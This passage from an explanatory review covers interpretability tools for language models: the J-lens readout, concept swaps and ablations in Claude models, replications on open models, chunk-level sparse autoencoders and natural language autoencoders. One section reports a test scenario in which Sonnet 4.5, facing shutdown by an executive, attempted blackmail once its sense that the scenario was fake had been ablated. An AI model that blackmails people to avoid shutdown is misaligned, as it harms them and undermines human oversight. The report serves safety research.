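$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

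The fraction is a Jacobian matrix. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever that text happens to do with it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore average over starting positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

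$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Suppose a direction raises the score for "restaurant" by 0.2 in every prompt. It raises the score for "Paris" by 5 in one prompt out of 1,000 and doesn't change it in the others. The average increases are 0.2 and 0.005, so the lens would associate the direction with "restaurant".

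To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of vocabulary items. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream, called the J-lens vector for one token. Researchers can add, remove or exchange these vectors. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, turns the formula into the logit lens.

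The list can include words that are unlikely to come next. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In another example, a user reports having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the readout contains "safely", "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The two texts share a topic and almost all their words, so the readout is more specific than a topic label. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The researchers didn't report changing the readout to see whether the answer changed, so this example shows only what the lens can read.

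The lens can also correct the label of an SAE feature. One feature apparently responds to something being made up, but its top passages are scientific prose about neutron capture, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, which suggests the label "technical writing". Its J-lens words are "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages include hoaxes and April Fools' papers.

### A band of middle layers

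The workspace paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers and numbers them from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produces mostly noise. It produces recognisable words from about layer 38 to layer 92, and in the last few layers it switches to the next token.

Within this band, the top word tends to stay the same across nearby positions. The researchers measured how often the same word was on top a few positions later, and compared this with shuffled positions. The rate was close to the shuffled baseline in early layers, rose sharply near the start of the band, and fell again towards the output. This agrees with the probing studies that found context-dependent meaning in the middle layers. However, it doesn't show whether these layers represent a situation or only a topic, because either would persist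 from word to word.

In an experiment with lists of words, the lens shows "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine" after the single word "shark". After eight animals, animal words dominate the readout, whether or not they have appeared in the list. If the list then changes to colours, one colour displaces most of the animal words.

With unrelated words, only about six of those already read are present at any comma, even counting every word that appears at any layer in the band. At a single layer, only one or two are present. So the many animal words probably don't record which animals the model has read. They seem to be how one shared category appears through the lens.

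In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache draw a similar conclusion about ordinary text. The lens typically finds about 25 active words at once, but these may be facets of one object or scene, and so best understood as a single "context". A restaurant meal could be such a context, which the lens might show as "waiter", "menu" and "bill". But so could the topic of restaurants, or the category shared by a list of animals, which involves no events.

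### Committing to one of two countries

The band could be an artefact of the lens, which might simply fail to read earlier layers. A further experiment therefore measured the activations without it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

$$e=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

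They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation $h_\alpha$ lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries:

$$s=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

An $s$ of 0 means country B and an $s$ of 1 means country A. In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so blended inputs stayed blended. From about layer 38, $s$ stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. Even for the most ambiguous blends, individual sentences in the later layers mostly ended up near one country or the other.

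The start of the band therefore does seem to matter to the model's processing. The change spans multiple layers, though. The range of $\alpha$ over which the activation moves from one country to the other narrows steeply between about layers 21 and 42. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of test after reading an early draft, and they still say that sudden, competitive entry into the workspace has not been fully demonstrated. The experiment also used blended embeddings that never occur in real text, and the model had to identify one word. Deciding whether "server" means a waiter or a computer is a related problem, but the evidence comes from other words.

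### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, the researchers exchanged it for "ant" inside the model. They put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the activation contains:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse of $V$, $V^{\dagger}$, finds the two coordinates, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. The rest of the activation stays the same. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

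Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the two are separate, and that the swaps don't work only by inserting part of the answer, as they might if the vector for "ant" contained some of "6".

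The model can also use the same representation to answer different questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps at ordinary strength worked in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps at twice that strength worked in 101. Countries accounted for 42 of the 76 successes and numbers for none. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been weak in the readout.

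The parts of an activation that the lens can describe have a disproportionate effect on such answers. For 90 questions, the researchers found a direction for the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into two parts. The first part, a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from reappearing in the J-lens directions in later layers.

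### Readable but unused

One of the paper's experiments shows directly that a representation can be readable without being used. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language, and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
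| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the language change partway through? (A French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named or reasoned about the language, but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting foreign sentences. Someone who had only read the activations would have found the same representation in all four tasks and might have assumed that the model used it the same way in each.

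The model must still represent Spanish in some form to continue the passage, but it doesn't seem to need the part that the lens reads. An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result, though the readout sometimes lacked the information altogether. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for a line's length, it answered "46" and numbers did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks.

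A restaurant feature could behave the same way. The model might use it to answer "Where is she?" but predict "tip" more directly, without it. To find out, researchers would need to remove such representations while the model reads ordinary text.

### What happens to ordinary text

The researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers by removing the activation's component along each. They left in place the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would have prevented the model from giving its answer even if its reasoning were undamaged. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

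The heavy version reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step. The effect was much smaller on documents like those the model was trained on, where the model's prediction changed little at most positions.

The removed representations may still be important for reading, because an average over all positions gives little weight to the few predictions that depend on understanding the context. Many tokens are easy to predict from grammar or the words just before them. For example, the next word after "as well" is often "as", whatever the text is about.

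The damage fell on predictions of that kind. The workspace paper describes four examples, in which the right word depended on:

- what a medical paper was about
- the historical background to a speech that the text quoted
- which country a botanist associated with a species name came from
- whether a text treated an imaging technique as a matter of medical diagnosis or of physics

In each case, the text never stated the relevant characterisation outright, and the removed directions often corresponded to words for it. After the ablation, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was generic and ignored the particular context. For sentence B, the equivalent would be predicting something like "note" or "message" instead of "tip" after "left a".

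These examples are the most direct evidence that a model uses a broad representation of context to predict ordinary text. But they are a small selection, and the ablation removed ten directions at a time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one direction. The characterisations describe topics, settings and framings, and none of the four examples requires the model to represent who did what to whom.

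Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary test that compares the use of nearby and distant context. The first word of each sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing the J-lens directions made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, the directions should matter most in texts where the soup and the tip are several sentences apart.

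### Fourteen tasks with and without the directions

The researchers also ran the ablation on fourteen tasks, and compared the damaged Sonnet 4.5 with an intact Haiku 4.5:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even for the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
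| Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions with an unspoken middle step, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

The mathematics finding makes sense if the directions hold intermediate results. Once a model has written "21" in its output, it can read the number from the text, so it doesn't have to keep it in its activations.

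The unaffected tasks are just as informative. Finding an answer in a passage can require knowing who did something, such as who wanted the soup in sentence B. If the model can still answer such questions after the ablation, its record of events and roles may lie largely outside the removed directions. That record may include the tags that seem to link people with their possessions or actions, since those tags don't correspond to any particular word.

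Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can no longer form an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on it. Alternatively, the ablation may have removed words that the model would have written a little later, which would fit much of the table. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make words more likely, and the ablation spared only the most likely *next* tokens. Most of the damaged tasks require the model to produce new words, while the unaffected ones offer a few options or contain the answer in the prompt.

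That explanation is incomplete. Writing out the steps of a mathematics problem also requires many new words, yet this ability was impaired comparatively little. In the spider question, the crucial word never appears in the answer. Both effects probably contribute, and the table alone doesn't show how much each matters for tasks such as summarising.

Anthropic's summary simplifies these results. It describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", where the J-space is the set of states that a small number of J-lens vectors can express. The procedure removed ten of the roughly 25 directions typically active at each position. The summary also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, even though scores on trivia questions fell sharply.

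Another experiment removed a model's assessment that its situation was fake. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, compared with none before the removal.

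This is evidence that the model uses its recognition of an artificial situation when it generates text. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a simpler possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The ablation may mainly stop the model from writing words such as "test", and the absence of those words may then change the rest of the response. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test.

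### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one vector for each vocabulary item, so it can represent a state only with single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" appears as "black". A situation without a convenient name might be spread over many words or not appear at all. At some positions, the top words make no sense to the researchers.

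The list of words also has no structure. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. For sentence B, a readout with "woman", "soup" and "waiter" would fit just as well if the waiter had asked the woman for soup.

The lens also accounts for little of the activation. With its typical number of active words, about 25, it explains at most about 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Most of what varies from one activation to another therefore lies outside the J-space. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information. In the workspace paper's comparison of SAE features with the lens, at most about 15% of the features in a layer pointed clearly towards a few words without simply promoting the next token. The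 features furthest from the lens mostly tracked syntax and formatting.

A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Past-tense sentences strongly activated a probe for tense, but the word "past" stayed far down the readout unless the model was asked about tense. Similarly, the early layers may contain no broad representations that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate. The experiment with blended countries shows that something changes near layer 38, but it doesn't rule out abstract representations in earlier layers.

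The researchers tried two ways to overcome the single-token limit. For the *template lens*, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using it, and averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for correlations between dimensions, which gave one direction per word. This lens found "photosynthesis" where the J-lens found only "phot". However, it sometimes picked up the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

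The *oracle lens* goes further by describing an activation with short phrases. It requires training two more models, and the researchers tested it on Haiku 4.5. At most positions, the phrases look like guesses at the upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often comment on the situation instead. For example, just before the final line of a faulty program, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identifies the fault. If these phrases reflect the activations accurately, the activations at these boundaries can hold an assessment of a passage as well as a record of its words.

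### Do the results hold in other models?

Anthropic released code for the method, and other researchers soon tried it on models whose weights are public. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. The original researchers had already found that ten prompts work nearly as well as 1,000. The results were mixed:

- The layers again formed blocks, but the middle one was less distinct and seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.
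- The lens recovered unspoken concepts in tests with several languages and with misspelled words.
- Swapping the middle step of a factual question had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. The test therefore didn't show that the model used the middle step separately.
- Tests of planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

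Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced by the evidence for some kind of internal working memory, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda's team did not report repeating the ablation on ordinary text, which is the most relevant experiment for situation features.

*J-Space* reproduced the readout in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, for a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" appeared at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This test used one prompt and no intervention, so it supports the readout method but not the claim that the model uses these representations to predict text.

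Some unofficial experiments suggest that the effect of these directions fades with distance. In *J-space, open models*, a researcher named Elie measured how much a small change at each layer alters the output at later positions. At the next token, at most a quarter of the immediate effect remained. Over longer distances, the effect of a change in the middle layers kept shrinking, more slowly than in the last layers but faster than in the early ones. If this is right, a word may persist in the readout because the model recomputes it at each position rather than storing it once. These experiments are weak evidence on their own, because an AI system ran most of them and wrote them up, and Elie disclaims expertise in the field.

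Researchers have also begun to use the lens as an ordinary tool. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses it to describe directions by the words they promote. Such uses depend on the lens being accurate but don't test whether it is.

In a new result on how a model interprets a situation, Nanda's team found that the lens often showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" when Qwen processed a sentence with an unclear genre or context. The lens can label more complex states in Qwen because the model's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. In one example, the phrases appeared after a line about a marching drummer boy, shortly before "song" or "poem". They were less common when earlier text had made the genre clear.

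The team then steered the model away from these phrases. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. Similar changes appeared in tests of rhyme and other wordplay, with two prompts of each kind and 50 responses per prompt. But simply ablating the phrases had little effect, and the steering was as strong as it could be without making the text incoherent. The phrases may help the model identify the kind of text it is reading, or they may only reflect its uncertainty, in which case the steering could have impaired the model in some other way.

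## Can interpretability tools be built to find features of whole passages?

Most of the features described so far come from SAEs that reconstruct one token position at a time. This training favours features for words, so a dictionary full of word-like features may reflect the SAE rather than the model. Some researchers have responded by training SAEs on longer stretches of text and by having language models write sentences describing activations. Others have gone back to studying single neurons.

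### Why reconstruction favours words

Suppose the activation at every position in a restaurant story has two perpendicular parts. One represents the meal, is the same at every position and has a squared length of 1. The other represents the word at that position and has a squared length of 9. An SAE that reproduces only the word part accounts for 90% of the total squared length, while one that reproduces only the meal part accounts for 10%. The loss measures squared error, so an SAE with too few features for both would learn features for the words.

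In practice, an SAE may have room for features of whole passages as well as features of words and formatting. It can use 100 or more features per token, and a single meal feature could help reconstruct activations at thousands of positions. The loss therefore favours the narrower features but does not rule out the broader ones.

Features can also come from the tool itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. The paper describes similar false findings in AI research, where SAEs and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but it still has a different vector for each token, which may be enough for an SAE to find word features.

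### Making neighbouring tokens agree

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept the token-by-token reconstruction but also trained part of the dictionary so that its features' activations stay similar from one token to the next. They did this because a topic usually lasts longer than a word.

The clearest account of the loss is in *Beyond Token Scale*, where Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a temporal SAE for comparison with their own designs. They reserved a fifth of the dictionary for the longer-lasting features. If $u_i$ holds the activations of these features at one token and $v_i$ holds those at the token before it, the added loss for pair $i$ is

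$$\ell_i=-\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/0.1)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/0.1)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, and $j$ runs over all the pairs in a training batch. The full loss also includes the same comparison in reverse.

Suppose a batch contains one pair of neighbouring tokens from a passage about a meal and another from a bug report. If a token in the meal passage has a similarity of 0.9 with its neighbour and 0.1 with the bug report, the loss is about 0.0003. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.31. Training therefore favours features that persist from token to token and differ between passages in the batch. Such features could equally represent a situation, a topic, a language or a document format.

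In the version Wang and colleagues trained, the wrong candidates also include other positions in the same passage. Features that stay constant over the whole passage make all these candidates equally good, which raises the loss. Training therefore favours features that last only a few words over features of whole passages.

### One set of features for a whole passage

An SAE can also treat a longer stretch of text as a single input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over one turn of a conversation, which is a single message from the user or the assistant. The number of active features grows with the length of the message in an ordinary SAE but is fixed in a turn-averaged one. A language model judged that the turn-averaged features described the turn's high-level characteristics more completely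 than the ordinary SAE's features did. Wang and colleagues mention step-level SAEs as a related approach. These reconstruct one step of written reasoning at a time, given the text before it.

Chunk-level SAEs, from September 2026, apply averaging to ordinary text. For a passage of $L$ tokens with activations $h_1,\dots,h_L$, the input is the mean

$$\mu=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}h_t$$

If the word parts at 100 positions in the restaurant story are independent and point in random directions, averaging mostly cancels them, and the squared length of their average falls from 9 to 0.09. The meal part stays at 1, so its share of the total rises from 10% to 92%. But real words are not independent, and a word or punctuation mark that appears throughout the passage remains in the average.

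Wang and colleagues therefore varied what the SAE had to predict as well as what it received. They took neighbouring passages from the same document, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. *Mean-Chunk* reconstructs the average it receives, while *Cross-Chunk* predicts the average of the neighbour. If $\hat{x}(\mu)$ is the SAE's output for the input $\mu$, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\lVert\hat{x}(\mu_1)-\mu_1\rVert^2$$

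$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert\hat{x}(\mu_1)-\mu_2\rVert^2+\lVert\hat{x}(\mu_2)-\mu_1\rVert^2\Big)$$

Training averages these over many passages and adds a small term that revives unused features. Another design, *Joint-Chunk*, combines both targets and predicts the neighbour from only half of the dictionary.

Imagine two passages about one meal. In the first, a woman reads the menu and chooses soup. In the second, the soup arrives and she leaves a tip. To keep the numbers small, let each average have just three entries, for the meal, the word "menu" and the word "tip". The first passage is then (2, 1, 0) and the second is (2, 0, 1). The table gives the squared error of three possible outputs when the SAE receives the first passage:

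| Output | Mean-Chunk, which must match (2, 1, 0) | Cross-Chunk, which must match (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Meal only: (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Meal and "menu": (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Meal and "tip": (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Keeping "menu" minimizes Mean-Chunk's error but doubles Cross-Chunk's. Cross-Chunk's error would be lowest if it predicted "tip", but it can learn to do so only if passages that mention menus often appear next to passages that mention tips. Otherwise, its safest output is the meal alone.

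Cross-Chunk must predict one part of a meal from another, so it can learn which events in a script tend to occur near each other. But its training doesn't encourage it to learn their order, because it uses the same encoder and decoder in both directions and receives no information about which passage came first. A passage about waiting for food could come after one about ordering or before one about paying, and Cross-Chunk has to make the same prediction in both cases.

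The model also processes each passage separately, with no attention to its neighbour. Otherwise, the activations of the later passage could contain information copied from the earlier one, which would make the prediction task too easy. Because of this separation, the features describe isolated excerpts and don't reflect earlier context, such as the previous chapters of a novel.

### What chunk-level SAEs found

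Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using one billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, about 128 of which are active for an average input. A token-level SAE takes one token as input, so it can produce about 16,000 feature activations for a 128-token passage, while a chunk-level SAE produces about 128 for the whole passage. The passages were 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens long.

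The researchers compared the chunk-level designs with their temporal SAE and with a standard token-level SAE of the BatchTopK type, which keeps the strongest activations in each batch:

| Test | Best chunk-level SAE | Best token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Random features judged "high-level" | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Related passage ranked in the top five | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (temporal) |
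| Backtracking recognised without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both) |

For the "high-level" figures, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A language model read ten passages that strongly activated each feature, all from different documents. A feature passed if one meaning or function explained at least six of the passages and wording alone could not explain the pattern. The share of features that passed doubled, which is good evidence that the training method affects how abstract a dictionary looks. The temporal SAE, at 16.8%, did no better than BatchTopK.

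A feature can pass this test without representing a situation. The judge was told to reject "generic topical consistency" but could accept related words alongside a concept, so a feature for dining vocabulary could pass. Nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed, so averaging alone evidently doesn't remove wording and format.

The retrieval test starts from one passage and ranks 749 candidates by how similar their features are to that passage's. One candidate comes from the same document, and the others are equally long passages from other documents. The test uses only pairs with little shared vocabulary, meaning that the words found in both passages make up at most a tenth of all the distinct words in the two combined. For example, two passages with 60 distinct words each could share 10, because they would have 110 distinct words between them and 10/110 is about 0.09. Random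 guessing would put the passage from the same document in the top five less than 1% of the time.

Cross-Chunk's 77.0% therefore can't come mainly from matching words. But the task closely resembles its training task, and two passages from one document also share a subject, a genre and an author. Cross-Chunk also did best at assigning scientific papers to fields such as economics and physics, which tests topic. Neither result shows that its features distinguish a passage describing a meal from an article about restaurants.

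### Backtracking without "wait"

The backtracking test is the closest to the one needed for situation features. Backtracking means giving up an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle, as when hikers find a path blocked and go back to try another. A writer can describe this without using the word "wait", and the word also appears where there is no backtracking, such as on a sign telling visitors to wait by the entrance.

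Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and cause and effect. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose one feature from each dictionary and set an activation threshold for detection, at which the feature responded to at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents. The language model then rewrote each of the other 100 passages twice, once keeping the reasoning without its typical words (*cue-free*) and once keeping those words without the reasoning (*cue-only*).

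Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the cue-free passages. The chosen features of the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%, about the rate expected in ordinary text. The comparison deliberately disadvantaged the token-level SAEs, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features and put those words into the cue-only passages. The test included no equivalent search for weaknesses in the chunk-level features. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Mean-Chunk can detect backtracking without cue words than that token-level SAEs in general cannot. On the original passages, which kept their cue words, the temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

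Across all five kinds of reasoning, the researchers also averaged the share of cue-free passages each method detected with the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignored. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never responded would score 50%, since it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. Joint-Chunk's advantage over that baseline is modest. The temporal SAE's score implies that its features responded to at least 48% of the cue-only passages, so the cue words alone often triggered them.

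Some of the difference comes from how researchers score a token-level SAE, since a single strongly activating token anywhere in a document could trigger a detection. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128 tokens before scoring, its backtracking feature's false detection rate on the cue-only passages fell by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate on the original passages also fell, by 31 points.

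### Does the model read an averaged feature?

Each of these SAEs uses activations from a single layer, so the results can't show where abstraction arises in the model. To find out, researchers would have to train the same kind of SAE at several depths, starting with the token embeddings, which contain no context. If averages of embeddings gave nearly as many high-level features as layer 21, the model's processing would have contributed little to them.

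That outcome is possible because averaging combines information that the model may have kept separate. Suppose the model represents "menu" at one position, "soup" at another and "tip" at a third. The average of these representations contains information about all three, so the SAE's encoder can respond to the combination, just as the toy unit responded to several restaurant cues. The resulting feature might detect meals very well even if only the SAE, and no part of the model, had combined the cues.

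An MLP neuron can't read the average, because it processes one position at a time, but an attention head can. If a head with copying matrix $W_{OV}$ gives equal weight to all $L$ positions in a passage, its output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{L}W_{OV}h_j=W_{OV}\,\mu$$

apart from the rescaling before attention. The architecture therefore allows a model to use passage averages. The chunk-level experiments don't test whether any head does.

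Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect the model's output. Wang and colleagues added the directions of 1,000 features from each dictionary, one at a time, to layer 21 at every position. A language model then judged whether the next 32 tokens were closer to the feature's description and still coherent. Mean-Chunk had the highest average score, so its directions are not all artifacts of the averaging.

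The comparison favours passage features in one respect. In the prompt for generating descriptions, the researchers asked for a topic, style or purpose and ruled out trigger words. A token-level feature for "menu" might therefore be described as "restaurant reviews" and score badly for producing the word "menu". The researchers also tried at least five strengths for each feature and kept the best result, which inflates every score. A neutral score is 50, but if a feature's effect were random, with scores of 45 and 55 equally likely at each strength, the best of five would be 55 in 31 cases out of 32.

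As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, steering can't show that the model ordinarily uses a direction. Adding the directions for "menu", "soup" and "tip" together would probably make a text more about restaurants, even if the model had no separate representation of a meal. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt looked for these vectors deliberately, and SAE directions may rarely behave this way. Even so, the examples show that a direction can steer a model successfully without having one fixed meaning.

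Researchers could test whether a model ordinarily uses a passage feature by ablating it throughout restaurant stories and comparing how much this worsens the model's predictions with how much ablating the individual word features does.

### Describing activations in sentences

A list of features does not show how its items are related, and neither does a J-lens readout. A sentence can show these relations, such as who ordered from whom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the list with ordinary text.

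A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* $V$ receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* $R$ reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

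The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. Before this stage, both models train on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60% to 80% after full training.

An NLA still reads a single position, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model in the main evaluations, but attention may have gathered information from the whole passage there. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that, long before it replied, the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker, which goes beyond the topic of the message. The researchers later found independent support for this in faulty training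 examples, where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- **Known answers.** They tested whether the descriptions contained information that the model should have, such as facts about a user that the text implied. The descriptions became more informative during training on each of three Claude models, but some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.
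- **Hidden codes.** The two models could have developed a private code in which, say, the order of the points carried the information. But reconstruction suffered only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.
- **Other tools.** SAE features generally supported the descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific.
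- **Edits.** The researchers changed a description, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation.

In one such edit, made when Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced references to rabbits and carrots with references to mice and cheese, and changed "habit" to "house". When steered at a suitable strength, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time.

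A second edit is stronger evidence, because the edited text didn't contain the intended answer. The model had a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction had less effect. The description apparently captured something about the model's circumstances that influenced its choice.

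### True themes and invented details

NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several positions were also more reliable. Deleting true statements from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

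This seriously limits the study of situations, because a theme may be only a topic, and the details distinguish one situation from another. If an activation contained only "restaurant", the verbaliser could still write about a waiter, a bowl of soup and a tip, because it is a language model and can fill in what usually happens at a meal. An accurate account of the meal in sentence B would therefore be weak evidence that the activation records who did what. Researchers could test this by swapping the woman and the waiter in the description. If the activation contains their roles, the swap should make the reconstruction worse, and the edited direction should change the model's answer about who asked for the soup.

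The broad style of the descriptions also comes partly from the tool. The verbaliser learns to write short paragraphs under topic headings from its initial training on summaries, and it keeps this style as training continues. An NLA may be biased towards accounts of whole passages, just as a token-level SAE is biased towards words.

### The case for going back to neurons
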